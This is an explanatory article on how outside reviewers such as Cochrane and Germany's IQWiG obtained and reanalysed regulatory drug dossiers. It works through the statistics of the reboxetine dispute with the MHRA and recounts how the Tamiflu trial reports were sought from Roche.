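# Tamiflu, Reboxetine and Other Cases Where Outsiders Reanalysed Regulatory Dossiers

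## What a drug dossier contains and what the public sees of it

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to convince a regulator that the medicine works and that its harms are tolerable. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and, for many drugs, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union. The company's evidence comes from clinical trials, in which volunteers take either the new drug or something to compare it with. The dossier is the full set of trial documents that the company submits or could submit. Doctors and patients rarely see it and rely instead on journal articles and the official product label, which are far shorter.

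Since about 2009, several groups independent of the company and the regulator have obtained all or large parts of drug dossiers and reanalysed the trials. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, did this for the influenza drug oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for Germany's statutory health system, did it for the antidepressant reboxetine. Both groups ended with a lower opinion of the drug than the published articles supported. Other researchers have contested some of the new conclusions, and much of the disagreement arises because people have read different records of the same trial.

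### One trial, six records

In a hypothetical trial of a flu drug, a 52-year-old woman goes back to the trial doctor on day five with a cough and a returning fever. The doctor listens to her chest, suspects pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic without ordering an X-ray.

The doctor records information for the trial on a case report form, on paper or on a screen. *Interim guidance on how to decide whether to include clinical study reports* (Jefferson, Boutron and colleagues, 2018), a guide for Cochrane's reviewers, describes these forms as typically the rawest detailed data on what happened in a trial. A form can run from a few pages to hundreds, but its design limits what gets recorded. If it has a tick-box for pneumonia and no field for an X-ray result, nobody reading it later can tell how sure the doctor was. Around 2009, only the trial staff, the company and its contractors, and regulators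 could have read a note on the form such as "chest infection, ?pneumonia".

The company's staff then enter the forms into a database and print patient listings, tables with a line for each participant or event. The rules for these listings come from E3, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1995. Under the American edition, FDA's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996), the company should list every adverse event both in the doctor's original words and under a "preferred term", usually from a standard dictionary. Without shared terms, a complaint that doctors describe in different ways wouldn't be counted together in the totals. But someone has to choose the term, and the woman's line might read "chest infection, ?pneumonia" in one column and "bronchitis" in the next, followed by severity, dates and outcome. The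 listings leave out whatever else the doctor noted on the form. A reader can still calculate totals from them, but can't reconstruct individual patients' entries from the totals.

The clinical study report is the company's complete account of the trial, and the listings sit in its appendices. It opens with a synopsis, usually of no more than three pages, and then follows roughly the order of a scientific article, in much greater detail. Under E3 the company should explain:

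- how it defined each outcome, and who judged whether an event had occurred;
- what it did about participants who dropped out;
- which analyses it changed after learning who had taken the drug;
- all the adverse events, including those that the doctors thought had nothing to do with the drug;
- each death and other serious event of special interest, in a short narrative ("serious" covers events that are life-threatening, put someone in hospital, cause lasting disability or cause a birth defect).

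The appendices contain the trial plan, called the protocol, and its amendments, along with the statistical methods, a blank case report form and the codes showing who received which treatment. They are meant to let a regulator repeat the critical analyses. The Tamiflu reports averaged about 1,300 pages.

Even a report of that size leaves things out, because E3 calls for completed case report forms only for deaths, other serious events and withdrawals because of an adverse event. The woman with the cough stayed at home and finished her tablets, so she appears only in a listing and in the totals of a table. Outsiders often get less than E3 prescribes. The EMA supplied 52,287 pages on 17 trials for *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?*, a review of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, but the pages included no completed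 forms. For *Reporting of harms outcomes*, a study of the obesity drug orlistat, Roche supplied reports on five trials but held back the modules with individual patient listings. Jefferson and colleagues add that study reports can themselves be incomplete or internally inconsistent.

Around 2009, almost nobody outside the companies and the regulators could read a study report. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues, 2012) describes how the German institute IQWiG relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had reports for fewer than 40% of the studies it assessed. When the maker of the inhaled insulin Exubera declined to provide reports, IQWiG turned to the EMA in March 2007, and the agency replied that it needed the maker's consent. That August, the EMA refused to give two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre the reports on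 two obesity drugs. They received the documents in February 2011, after a complaint to the European ombudsman. By then the EMA had changed its policy and begun to release reports on request. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) recounts that the FDA had long maintained that freedom of information law did not cover companies' safety and effectiveness data.

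The FDA does publish its own staff's reviews online, for drugs approved since 1997. Erick Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, wrote a guide to using them, *How to access and process FDA drug approval packages* (2013). For the antidepressant Effexor XR, the statistical review runs to 98 pages and the medical review to 184. FDA statisticians obtain the raw data and check whether they can reproduce the company's findings, which journal reviewers typically cannot do, as Turner points out elsewhere. The medical review should also list all the trials, published or not. In the Effexor XR file, Turner's group found that one of the three main trials, whose main result was not statistically significant, had never been published.

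The drawbacks of FDA reviews are mostly practical. Reviewers may give the trials they consider pivotal more attention than the rest, and the agency blacks out trade secrets. Many files are scanned images that a computer cannot search, and often only the review for a drug's first approved use is online. If the FDA has not approved a drug, there may be nothing to read. In *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US consumer group, quotes the rule that an application's data stay closed until the agency sends an approval letter, even when the application's existence is public knowledge. Papers for the FDA's public advisory meetings are a partial way round this. The EMA's counterpart to the FDA reviews is the European public assessment report.

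The product label is the official description of the drug for doctors: its uses, doses, dangers and side effects. Anyone can read it. The company writes the label, and the FDA reviews and approves the text, as Schwartz and Woloshin explain in *The Drug Facts Box* (2013). Their examples show that a label can leave out important findings. In trials of zoledronic acid, a treatment for the high blood calcium that some cancers cause, mortality rose from 19% to 33% at a dose of 8 mg, which the FDA did not approve. The label includes a warning about kidney damage at that dose but does not mention the deaths. For the antipsychotic Abilify, as an add-on treatment for depression, the label gives no figures for benefit, only a statement that the drug did better than placebo on a rating scale. A label can also be stricter than the journals. The FDA made Roche state on the Tamiflu label that the drug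 had not been shown to reduce complications of influenza, although a 2003 journal analysis reported that it did.

The last document is the journal article, of perhaps ten pages, and most of medicine knows the trial only through it. A survey cited by Jefferson and colleagues found that around three quarters of 348 systematic reviews published in 2014 relied solely on journal articles. The article omits the listings and usually the protocol and the analysis plan, and readers cannot know how the authors chose what to keep. Presentation matters too. Schwartz and Woloshin found that graphs in the two articles on Abilify in depression showed, for instance, only 10 points of a 60-point scale. Both abstracts called the drug "well tolerated", although 25% of the people taking it developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, against 4% on placebo. An article that reports only "pneumonia" and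 the most common side effects may leave out the woman with the cough entirely.

### Four ways a summary can mislead

Reviewers can generally detect a distortion only by comparing two records of the same trial. In the cases that follow, they found four kinds of distortion.

| Defect | Invented example | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing trials | A company tests a sleeping pill in two trials and publishes only the one in which it worked. | The regulator's list of trials |
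| Missing or changed outcomes | The protocol names days in hospital as the main outcome, and the article gives hours of fever instead. | The protocol and its amendments |
| Weak ascertainment | A trial counts as pneumonia whatever participants report as pneumonia, with no X-ray. | The outcome definitions and the blank case report form |
| Reclassified events | A doctor writes "seizure" and the company's table counts it as "tremor". | The listings or the completed forms |

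Publication bias occurs when trials go unpublished because of their results. Selective outcome reporting means leaving out or switching the outcomes that a published trial measured. In a systematic review, Kerry Dwan and colleagues examined a closely related problem, in which the article keeps the outcome but the authors choose among several ways of analysing it after seeing which gives the best result. For example, they might leave out everyone who stopped taking the tablets.

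Outcome ascertainment is how a trial establishes that an event took place, and it can be weak without anyone having hidden anything. The dossier can reveal that no one took the X-rays needed to confirm a diagnosis, but it can't supply them. Reclassified events require the most detailed records in the dossier to detect. If an article copies a faulty table from the study report, the two will match, and only the doctor's own description of the event will show the error.

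### The arithmetic of a trial

Many drug trials use a placebo, a dummy treatment made to look and taste like the drug. People with flu recover anyway, and people with depression often improve, so recovery on the drug proves little by itself. The evidence is the difference in results between two groups that were assigned at random and so differed only by chance before treatment. Other trials compare the new drug with an older one. If the aim is to show that the two work equally well, E3 requires the company to give reasons for thinking the trial could have told a working drug from a useless one, because similar results could also mean that neither drug worked.

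Suppose 1,000 people take the invented flu drug and 1,000 take placebo, and doctors record pneumonia in 20 people on the drug and 40 on placebo. The risks are 2% and 4%, so the risk ratio is 0.5. The odds are the number of people who had pneumonia divided by the number who did not, or 20/980 and 40/960, so the odds ratio is 0.49. For either ratio, 1 means no difference. The two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare but differ more when events are common. If 60% of patients improve on an antidepressant and 50% on placebo, the risk ratio is 1.2 and the odds ratio is 1.5. A reader who mistakes that odds ratio for a risk ratio will think the drug is better than it is.

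The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one of them to benefit. If the drug lowers a risk from 4% to 2%, the number is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = 50. It can't be calculated from the ratio of the two risks alone. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement claiming that the cholesterol drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, so about 77 people would have to take it for four years to prevent one stroke.

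Chance could account for some of the gap between 20 cases and 40. A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true values compatible with the data. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval for a risk ratio is usually calculated on a logarithmic scale. The standard error here is √(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/40 − 1/1,000) = 0.27, and ln 0.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.85 for the risk ratio. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1.

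A meta-analysis combines the results of trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose the company ran a second trial of the same size, with 40 cases of pneumonia in each group.

| | Pneumonia on drug | Pneumonia on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 0.50 (0.29 to 0.85) |
| Trial B | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 1.00 (0.65 to 1.54) |
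| Both, pooled | 60 of 2,000 | 80 of 2,000 | 0.76 (0.54 to 1.06) |

Trial B had more events, so it gets about 60% of the weight. The calculation assumes that both trials estimated the same underlying effect, and reviewers have to justify that assumption.

### Reversed and unsupported conclusions

If the company published only Trial A, its claim that the drug reduces pneumonia looked sound. Once an outsider finds Trial B in the dossier and pools the two, the interval includes 1, so the claim is unsupported, meaning that the full record doesn't establish it. The claim may still be true, because the interval also includes 0.6, which would mean the drug prevents two cases in five. A conclusion is reversed when the full record shows it to be false. That would require something like a pooled interval from 0.97 to 1.04, which rules out a useful benefit.

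The exact wording of the company's claim matters. In this example, "the drug halves the risk of pneumonia" is harder to defend than "the drug reduces it", because 0.5 falls just outside the pooled interval. The outsiders' wording matters too. Doshi and colleagues wrote that earlier claims of Tamiflu's effectiveness "were not supported by the available evidence", which is weaker than saying the drug does not work.

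What a reanalysis can show also depends on the kind of defect. If a trial had no reliable way of diagnosing pneumonia, rereading its files will seldom prove that the drug failed to prevent pneumonia, but it can show that nobody knows whether it did. A statement that no participant had a seizure is easier to overturn, because a single case report form can disprove it.

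## Reboxetine and the trials that were never published

Reboxetine is an antidepressant that acts mainly on noradrenaline, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Pfizer sells it as Edronax, and several European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, have licensed it since 1997. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010), in *Finding studies on reboxetine*, recount that the US FDA gave preliminary approval in 1999, based mostly on trials from other countries. After receiving the results of new American and Canadian trials, the FDA refused final approval in 2001, citing "a lack of compelling evidence of efficacy". The refusal did not affect the European licences.

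Reboxetine never sold in large amounts. In 2008 German doctors prescribed 6.7 million daily doses of it, out of 974 million for all antidepressants. A day's treatment cost around €2, almost four times as much as the usual choice, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) such as fluoxetine (Prozac) or paroxetine.

### How IQWiG got the reports

IQWiG, a German non-profit foundation set up in 2004, advises the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers. A levy on hospital and outpatient care pays for most of IQWiG's work. In 2005 the G-BA asked it to assess several newer antidepressants.

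IQWiG depended on companies' cooperation, so it asked them to sign an agreement. Each company would list every trial it had sponsored, published or not, provide full documents on the trials IQWiG selected, and let IQWiG publish whatever it used. The list matters most, because a company can bias an assessment by choosing which trials to mention, without falsifying any data.

Pfizer supplied a list of published trials and the documents from its European licence application, but no complete list of the unpublished trials. IQWiG's staff found passing mentions of the others in review articles. They found nothing in trial registries or on the websites of the EMA and the FDA. By June 2009, according to IQWiG's *Preliminary report on antidepressants published* (2009), the staff had counted at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, and had usable data on about 1,600 of those patients.

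IQWiG declined to assess reboxetine from such incomplete data, although pooling the available results would have favoured the drug, and provisionally concluded that no benefit had been proved. It announced this under the headline *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), and its director, Peter Sawicki, accused the company of "cheating the participants" in its trials. Pfizer publicly replied that it had provided sufficient data, meaning the data it considered suitable for a benefit assessment. The American broadcaster CBS covered the dispute in *Pfizer Violated Own Rules to Hide Depression Drug Studies*, which compared the accusation with the company's published disclosure policy. Pfizer then changed its mind and sent most of the missing reports.

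The documents came from the company, under public pressure, rather than from a regulator. The German regulator had not overlooked them when it licensed the drug in December 1997; five of the eight placebo-controlled trials that IQWiG eventually analysed finished between 1998 and 2000. The regulators' later conduct is harder to judge. Wieseler and colleagues point out that European regulators don't have to review a drug again when the FDA rejects it. The regulators' full assessments of reboxetine were also not public, so outsiders couldn't tell what regulators had made of the later trials.

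### What the full set of trials showed

IQWiG finished its report in November 2009, and the BMJ published the main results a year later. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Each trial compared reboxetine with placebo, an SSRI or both for at least six weeks. Data on 3,033 of the patients (74%) had not been published.

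Eyding and colleagues counted three trials as unpublished even though journal articles had reported some of their results. The article on trial 050, which had 450 patients, covered only sexual dysfunction and other side effects, not whether the patients' depression had improved. Articles on trials 047 and 052 reported on subgroups. Counting these trials as unpublished is reasonable for the question of whether the drug works, though strictly they are cases of selective outcome reporting.

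The trials measured depression on the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire that a clinician scores. "Response" meant that a patient's score fell by at least half. "Remission" meant that it ended below a fixed threshold, 10 points in nearly every trial. The results were poor for reboxetine:

| Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Remission | 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51) |
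| Placebo | Response, leaving out trial 091 | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) |
| SSRIs | Remission | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| SSRIs | Response | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.95) |
| Placebo | At least one adverse event | 2.14 (1.59 to 2.88) |
| Placebo | Stopped because of an adverse event | 2.21 (1.45 to 3.37) |
| Fluoxetine | Stopped because of an adverse event | 1.79 (1.06 to 3.05) |

A ratio above 1 favours reboxetine in the first four rows and counts against it in the last three. About 12% of people on reboxetine dropped out because of side effects, compared with 6% on placebo. Serious adverse events were rare and did not differ measurably between the groups.

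The trials do not seem to have been too insensitive to show that any antidepressant works. In the four that included both an SSRI group and a placebo group, the SSRIs beat both placebo and reboxetine, while reboxetine did not differ significantly from placebo. The SSRI doses were also fairly low in five of the 13 trials, which if anything should have made reboxetine look better in the comparison of benefits, though it might have made the SSRIs look better on side effects.

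The SSRI result contradicted an earlier meta-analysis by Papakostas and colleagues, which found no significant difference in response in the same set of trials. Eyding and colleagues repeated the calculation using the earlier group's method and still found reboxetine inferior. They couldn't explain the discrepancy because the earlier article reported only ratios and confidence intervals, not the underlying patient numbers.

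### The 115% overestimate, worked by hand

Eyding and colleagues calculated that the published data overestimated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115%. The 115% figure is for remission, which seven trials compared between reboxetine and placebo. Only one of those trials, trial 014, had been published in full.

In trial 014, 60 of 126 people on reboxetine went into remission and 66 did not, so the odds of remission were 60/66 = 0.909. On placebo, 34 of 128 did and 94 did not, so the odds were 34/94 = 0.362. The odds ratio is 0.909/0.362 = 2.51.

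Across all seven trials, 455 of 1,064 people went into remission on reboxetine and 413 of 1,058 on placebo. The odds of remission were 455/609 = 0.747 on reboxetine and 413/645 = 0.640 on placebo, which gives an odds ratio of 1.17. This calculation pools the patients from all the trials. A proper meta-analysis compares the groups within each trial before combining the trials, but here it also gives 1.17.

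The overestimate is the published odds ratio divided by the complete one, minus one: 2.51/1.17 − 1 = 1.15, or 115%.

It is easy to misread. IQWiG (2010) told the press that with all trials included the positive effects were "only about half the size". The odds ratio did fall by about half, but an odds ratio of 1 already means no effect, so a fall from 2.51 to 1.17 removes most of the benefit. The percentages make this plainer:

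| Remission | Trial 014 only | All seven trials |
|---|---|---|
| On reboxetine | 47.6% | 42.8% |
| On placebo | 26.6% | 39.0% |
| Difference | 21.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Number needed to treat | 5 | 27 |

By this measure the published trial exaggerated the benefit more than fivefold. The 27 is a best estimate, and the interval around 1.17 includes the possibility of no benefit. Most of the change comes from people on placebo, who did much worse in trial 014 than elsewhere, while people on reboxetine did about the same. The 115% is also imprecise because it depends on a single trial of about 250 people, with an interval from 1.49 to 4.25.

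Leaving trials unpublished also hid harm. In the two published placebo-controlled trials, people stopped treatment because of side effects at nearly the same rate on reboxetine (15 of 154) as on placebo (16 of 156). When the other six trials were added, the rate on reboxetine was double the rate on placebo.

These distortions reached doctors through NICE, Britain's guideline body, which had relied on published studies when it described reboxetine as superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants. Eyding and colleagues wrote that these conclusions could no longer be supported.

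### Mirtazapine, where the missing data changed nothing

The first version of IQWiG's report also lacked some data on mirtazapine, another antidepressant. IQWiG had found at least 31 trials that might be relevant, but the drug's maker, Essex Pharma, had not provided reports on four of them and had sent incomplete documents on the rest. IQWiG still assessed mirtazapine because it had 27 trials to work with. It found that more patients improved on the drug than on placebo, but warned that the missing data might alter the result.

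Essex Pharma, like Pfizer, provided more data after the publicity. In *Antidepressants* (2009), which announced the final report, IQWiG withdrew the warning but kept its finding that mirtazapine helped more patients than placebo did, and that more patients stopped taking it because of side effects. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues confirm in *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010) that the extra data did not affect the conclusion about mirtazapine. They write that the verdict on reboxetine changed from "no statement possible" to "no benefit proven".

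Withholding data is therefore a reason for doubt, but it does not reliably show what the data contain. Essex Pharma's reluctance to share its data had raised doubts about a result that held up. Two drugs are too few to show which outcome is typical, and IQWiG's staff later studied that question on a larger scale.

### The regulators' answer

The BMJ paper prompted a second reanalysis, by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses drugs in the United Kingdom, and the European regulators' working party on drug safety. European regulators had themselves approved the drug. The MHRA's *Reboxetine* (2011) concluded that the balance of benefits and risks "remains positive". It pooled response in 11 placebo-controlled trials, compared with IQWiG's seven, and reported an odds ratio of 1.47, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.97.

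The 11 trials are below. The odds ratios follow from the MHRA's counts of patients.

| Trial | Weeks | Patients | Response on reboxetine | Response on placebo | Odds ratio | In IQWiG's seven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 009 | 4 | Inpatients | 14/26 | 9/24 | 1.94 | No |
| 008 | 4 | Inpatients | 50/84 | 30/85 | 2.70 | No |
| 091 | 6 | Inpatients | 20/27 | 5/25 | 11.43 | No |
| 032b | 8 | Mainly elderly inpatients | 4/24 | 5/26 | 0.84 | No |
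| 014 | 8 | Mainly inpatients | 69/124 | 43/128 | 2.48 | Yes |
| 015 | 6 | Mainly inpatients | 65/110 | 58/111 | 1.32 | Yes |
| 045 | 8 | Mainly outpatients | 38/88 | 39/86 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 049 | 8 | Outpatients | 40/101 | 34/101 | 1.29 | Yes |
| 050 | 8 | Outpatients | 60/144 | 63/143 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 047 | 8 | Mainly outpatients | 120/238 | 108/239 | 1.23 | Yes |
| 046 | 8 | Mainly outpatients | 144/252 | 136/247 | 1.09 | Yes |

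Trials 008 and 009 lasted four weeks, and IQWiG required at least six. Six to eight weeks is the usual length for trials of this kind, and IQWiG's plan for the assessment dates from 2008, before Pfizer sent the missing reports. Still, the rule excluded a good result for the drug. The design, size and results of trial 008 match those of a study that Ban and colleagues published in 1998. Eyding and colleagues reported its result in their discussion and explained that they had left it out because it was too short.

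Trial 032b ran for eight weeks, so length can't explain its absence. IQWiG also required doses in line with the German licence, and that may be the reason. The MHRA lists the trial's dose as 2 to 6 mg a day in one place and 4 to 10 mg in another, while the trials IQWiG pooled mostly used 8 to 10 mg. Trial 032b had 50 patients and its result slightly favoured placebo, so its absence makes little difference.

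Trial 091 caused the sharpest disagreement. It met IQWiG's rules, and Eyding and colleagues included it in their analysis of harms. But its odds ratio for response, 11.43, was so far from the others that about two thirds of the variation among the eight trials was beyond what chance would explain. Their protocol ruled out pooling when that share exceeded one half, so they reported trial 091 separately and pooled the other seven. In a notice to doctors, also called *Reboxetine* (2011), the MHRA called the trial pivotal and objected that an outlying result is not an adequate reason to omit a valid study.

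The MHRA was right to question the removal of the most favourable trial from an analysis that then found no significant benefit. But there are reasons to be wary of trial 091 besides its result. It had 56 patients, and 57% of those on placebo dropped out, compared with 14% of those on reboxetine. The analysis used the last recorded score of each patient who left early as their final score. Because depression often lifts with time, this method can make a group with many early departures look worse than it would have if those patients had stayed.

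### Testing the choices

The published counts are enough to check how much each choice matters. A standard random-effects calculation (the DerSimonian–Laird method), which allows the drug's true effect to differ from trial to trial, reproduces both sides' results. The same calculation on other combinations of trials gives:

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio for response (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| IQWiG's seven | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) |
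| IQWiG's seven plus 091 | 1.38 (1.00 to 1.89) |
| IQWiG's seven plus 008 | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |
| The regulators' 11 without 091 | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.71) |
| The regulators' 11 | 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97) |
| The six trials begun in 1987–1991 | 2.24 (1.36 to 3.71) |
| The five trials begun in 1997–2000 | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.33) |

IQWiG's finding of no significant difference was fragile, because adding either trial 091 or trial 008 makes the difference significant. The regulators' finding doesn't depend on the outlier, so it was more robust on the narrow question of whether reboxetine beats placebo at all.

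The last two rows matter more, though. The early trials, mostly in hospital patients, show a large benefit, and the later ones, mostly in outpatients, show little or none, so an average of the two describes neither group well. The MHRA also doubted that an overall meta-analysis was the right approach, and called its own result and IQWiG's "fairly similar". By its count, about 51% of patients responded on reboxetine and 44 to 46% on placebo, whichever set of trials one uses.

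The MHRA offered the hospital setting and the severity of the illness as the two main explanations for the early trials' better results. For severity, it relied on trials 046 and 047, the only two that had enrolled a wide range of patients. In each trial, the response rate among patients with severe depression was about 8 percentage points higher on reboxetine than on placebo. Among those with mild or moderate depression, placebo did better in both trials. A test of whether the drug's effect differed between the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen by chance alone.

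The other trials don't fit this explanation well. According to the MHRA, nearly all the patients in the remaining nine had severe depression. Three of those nine, trials 045, 049 and 050, took place wholly or mainly among outpatients. Across the three, 41% of patients responded on reboxetine and 41% on placebo. If severity determined whether reboxetine worked, it should have beaten placebo in these trials. The MHRA's report is also inconsistent about whom the drug helps, since its discussion section describes reboxetine as effective in "moderate or severe" depression but its conclusions find no benefit in moderate cases.

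The hospital setting is a better explanation. IQWiG had identified it in advance as a possible influence on the drug's effect, and Eyding and colleagues found that it did matter. The MHRA suggested that hospital patients tolerate side effects better because staff support and supervise them, so they stay on the drug long enough to benefit. But the hospital trials were also the oldest, and some were very small. Separating these explanations would require data on individual participants, and Eyding and colleagues had only group totals.

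IQWiG and the regulators asked different questions about reboxetine's harms, so their findings can both be right. IQWiG found that more people had side effects on reboxetine than on placebo. The regulators looked for side effects that the label did not already mention and found none.

### Where the evidence and the drug stand

A later, much larger analysis supports a position between the two. Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, combined 522 trials with 116,477 participants, and had unpublished information on about half of the trials. They used a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. If drug A has been tested against B, and B against placebo, the two results can be combined to estimate how A compares with placebo. They included trials as short as four weeks.

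All 21 drugs beat placebo. Reboxetine came last, with an odds ratio for response of 1.37 (plausible range 1.16 to 1.63), compared with 2.13 for amitriptyline, the best drug. In trials that compared antidepressants directly, reboxetine was again among the least effective and among the drugs patients most often stopped taking. Cipriani and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate at best. If 44% of patients respond on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.37 would mean about 52% respond on reboxetine, or one extra response for every 13 people who take it.

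That figure of 1.37 lies inside both earlier intervals. It counts against the BMJ paper's description of reboxetine as "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant". An interval from 0.98 to 1.56 did not establish that the drug was ineffective. IQWiG's own report had used the more careful wording "benefit not proven". The unpublished trials did overturn the belief that reboxetine worked as well as other antidepressants, and the European review did not dispute the comparison with SSRIs.

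On 16 September 2010, before the regulators replied, Germany's Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) removed reboxetine from statutory insurance coverage, except where a doctor can justify it for an individual patient. The committee explained in its *Zusammenfassende Dokumentation über die Änderung der Arzneimittel-Richtlinie (AM-RL)* (2010) that a licence shows a drug is effective and safe enough to sell, but insurance law can also require proof that patients benefit.

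Pfizer had asked for exemptions, including one for severe depression, for which it cited a 2003 review by Montgomery and colleagues that pooled four trials, among them 091 and the one by Ban and colleagues. The committee replied that Montgomery and colleagues had selected severely ill patients retrospectively and had not tested whether severity changed the drug's effect. It accepted that there was a hint of benefit in hospital patients but did not consider this proof. Pfizer also wanted an exemption for patients who take reboxetine in addition to another antidepressant, and offered two studies that had no comparison group. The committee made no changes.

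The trade publication PharmaTimes reported in *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine* that, after the BMJ paper, Pfizer maintained that reboxetine was effective and that it disclosed its trial results to regulators worldwide. That defence does not address IQWiG's complaint, because the regulators did not let anyone else see those results.

The European review left the licence unchanged, so doctors could still prescribe reboxetine in countries that had approved it. The MHRA noted in 2011 that British doctors used it little, because NICE reserved drugs like it for people who had not responded to SSRIs or could not tolerate them. In Germany, the exclusion seems to have still applied in 2019, when *Prüfticker*, KVBW's bulletin for doctors in Baden-Württemberg, cited it alongside current product information for the two German brands, Edronax and Solvex.

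## How the Tamiflu reports were obtained

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu because they believed it prevented complications of influenza, such as pneumonia, and kept people out of hospital. The main source for that belief was a 2003 article in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, who pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. Roche supported the analysis, four of the six authors worked for the company, and a fifth was its paid consultant. Only two of the ten trials had appeared as full journal articles. The other eight, with 2,691 patients, were known from conference papers and abstracts, and in one case only from "data on file" at Roche.

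### One analysis behind the stockpiles

Doshi and colleagues found the claim in statements by the US Department of Health and Human Services, the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on flu policy, the Australian regulator and the EMA. They traced most, and perhaps all, of these statements to Kaiser and colleagues. The department's 2005 pandemic plan predicted that Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions by about half and reduce deaths. In the Cochrane group's interim review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2012) reported that the plan cited no evidence for this, but that a 2004 draft had relied on the Kaiser article alone. (Neuraminidase inhibitors are the class of flu drugs that includes Tamiflu.) Governments had stockpiled nearly 7.6 billion Swiss francs'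 worth of the drug before the 2009 pandemic.

The FDA knew of the same trials and did not accept the claim. On the American label, Roche had to state that Tamiflu "has not been shown to prevent" serious bacterial infections. The European label reported that 8.6% of patients on Tamiflu (116 of 1,350) had a lower respiratory complication, mainly bronchitis, that was treated with antibiotics, compared with 12.7% on placebo (135 of 1,063). If that difference is real, about 24 people have to take the drug to prevent one such complication.

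Roche later explained the discrepancy in written answers to the BMJ, published in full in *Roche responds* (Cohen, 2012). The FDA would not accept a doctor's clinical diagnosis of pneumonia, bronchitis or sinusitis without evidence such as a chest X-ray. Roche's trials had not collected such evidence, so the FDA treated the claim as unsupported, not as false. The woman with the cough in the earlier example, who got an antibiotic but no X-ray, could be counted as having a complication in Europe but not in the United States.

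Roche's websites differed in the same way. *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (Doshi, 2009) quotes the company's global site as promising a "67 percent reduction in secondary complications" in otherwise healthy people. Roche's American site said Tamiflu had not been proven to have a positive impact on pneumonia or influenza-related death, and a footnote said the site was for US audiences only. Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, still tells US patients that the drug does not prevent bacterial infections that may come with the flu.

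Doshi and colleagues also write that the FDA cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming an effect on complications, and they refer to a letter of 14 April 2000. FDA's *Warning Letters and Untitled Letters to Pharmaceutical Companies 2000* lists no other letter to Roche about Tamiflu. The summary of a trade press report, Pink Sheet's *Roche Tamiflu Ad Letter Continues FDA Scrutiny Of New Flu Drugs*, mentions only one objection, that the phrase "reduces the duration of the flu" overstated the drug's efficacy. This objection concerns symptoms, so the label is better evidence of the FDA's view on complications.

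### A question from a paediatrician

Cochrane had also accepted the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications. Its review of flu drugs in healthy adults, last updated in 2008, gave an odds ratio of 0.32 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.57) for lower respiratory complications in people taking Tamiflu. When the flu pandemic began in 2009, the British and Australian governments commissioned another update. Tom Jefferson, who led it, told his colleagues that he expected "no new effectiveness data".

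On 14 July 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent Cochrane a comment. Cohen (2009) reproduces it in *Complications*. Hayashi had noticed that the 0.32 came from Kaiser and colleagues, not from an analysis by Cochrane's reviewers. He wrote that Tamiflu and placebo did not differ significantly in complications in the two published trials. He gave an odds ratio of 1.81 for those two trials and 4.37 for the other eight, which nobody at Cochrane had read. He evidently calculated these ratios so that a figure above 1 favours the drug, which means that most of the apparent benefit came from the eight unread trials.

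Doshi, a member of the review team, describes Jefferson's attempts to get the files. In August Jefferson wrote to Kaiser and his coauthors, who replied that they no longer had the files and that he should ask Roche. An author of one of the published trials also sent him to Roche. He asked the company in early September, and on 2 October it sent him a confidentiality agreement that forbade him to disclose "the existence and terms of this Agreement". Jefferson did not sign it. He asked for clarification but received none.

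On 8 October Roche declined to send the data because another group was starting a similar analysis. Two weeks later it unexpectedly emailed seven excerpts from its trial reports, each 10 to 17 pages long. The reviewers judged that these contained too little detail to check the trials' methods or the figures on complications, and they dropped the Kaiser article from their analysis. On 8 December 2009 the BMJ published the update, which did not conclude that Tamiflu reduces complications.

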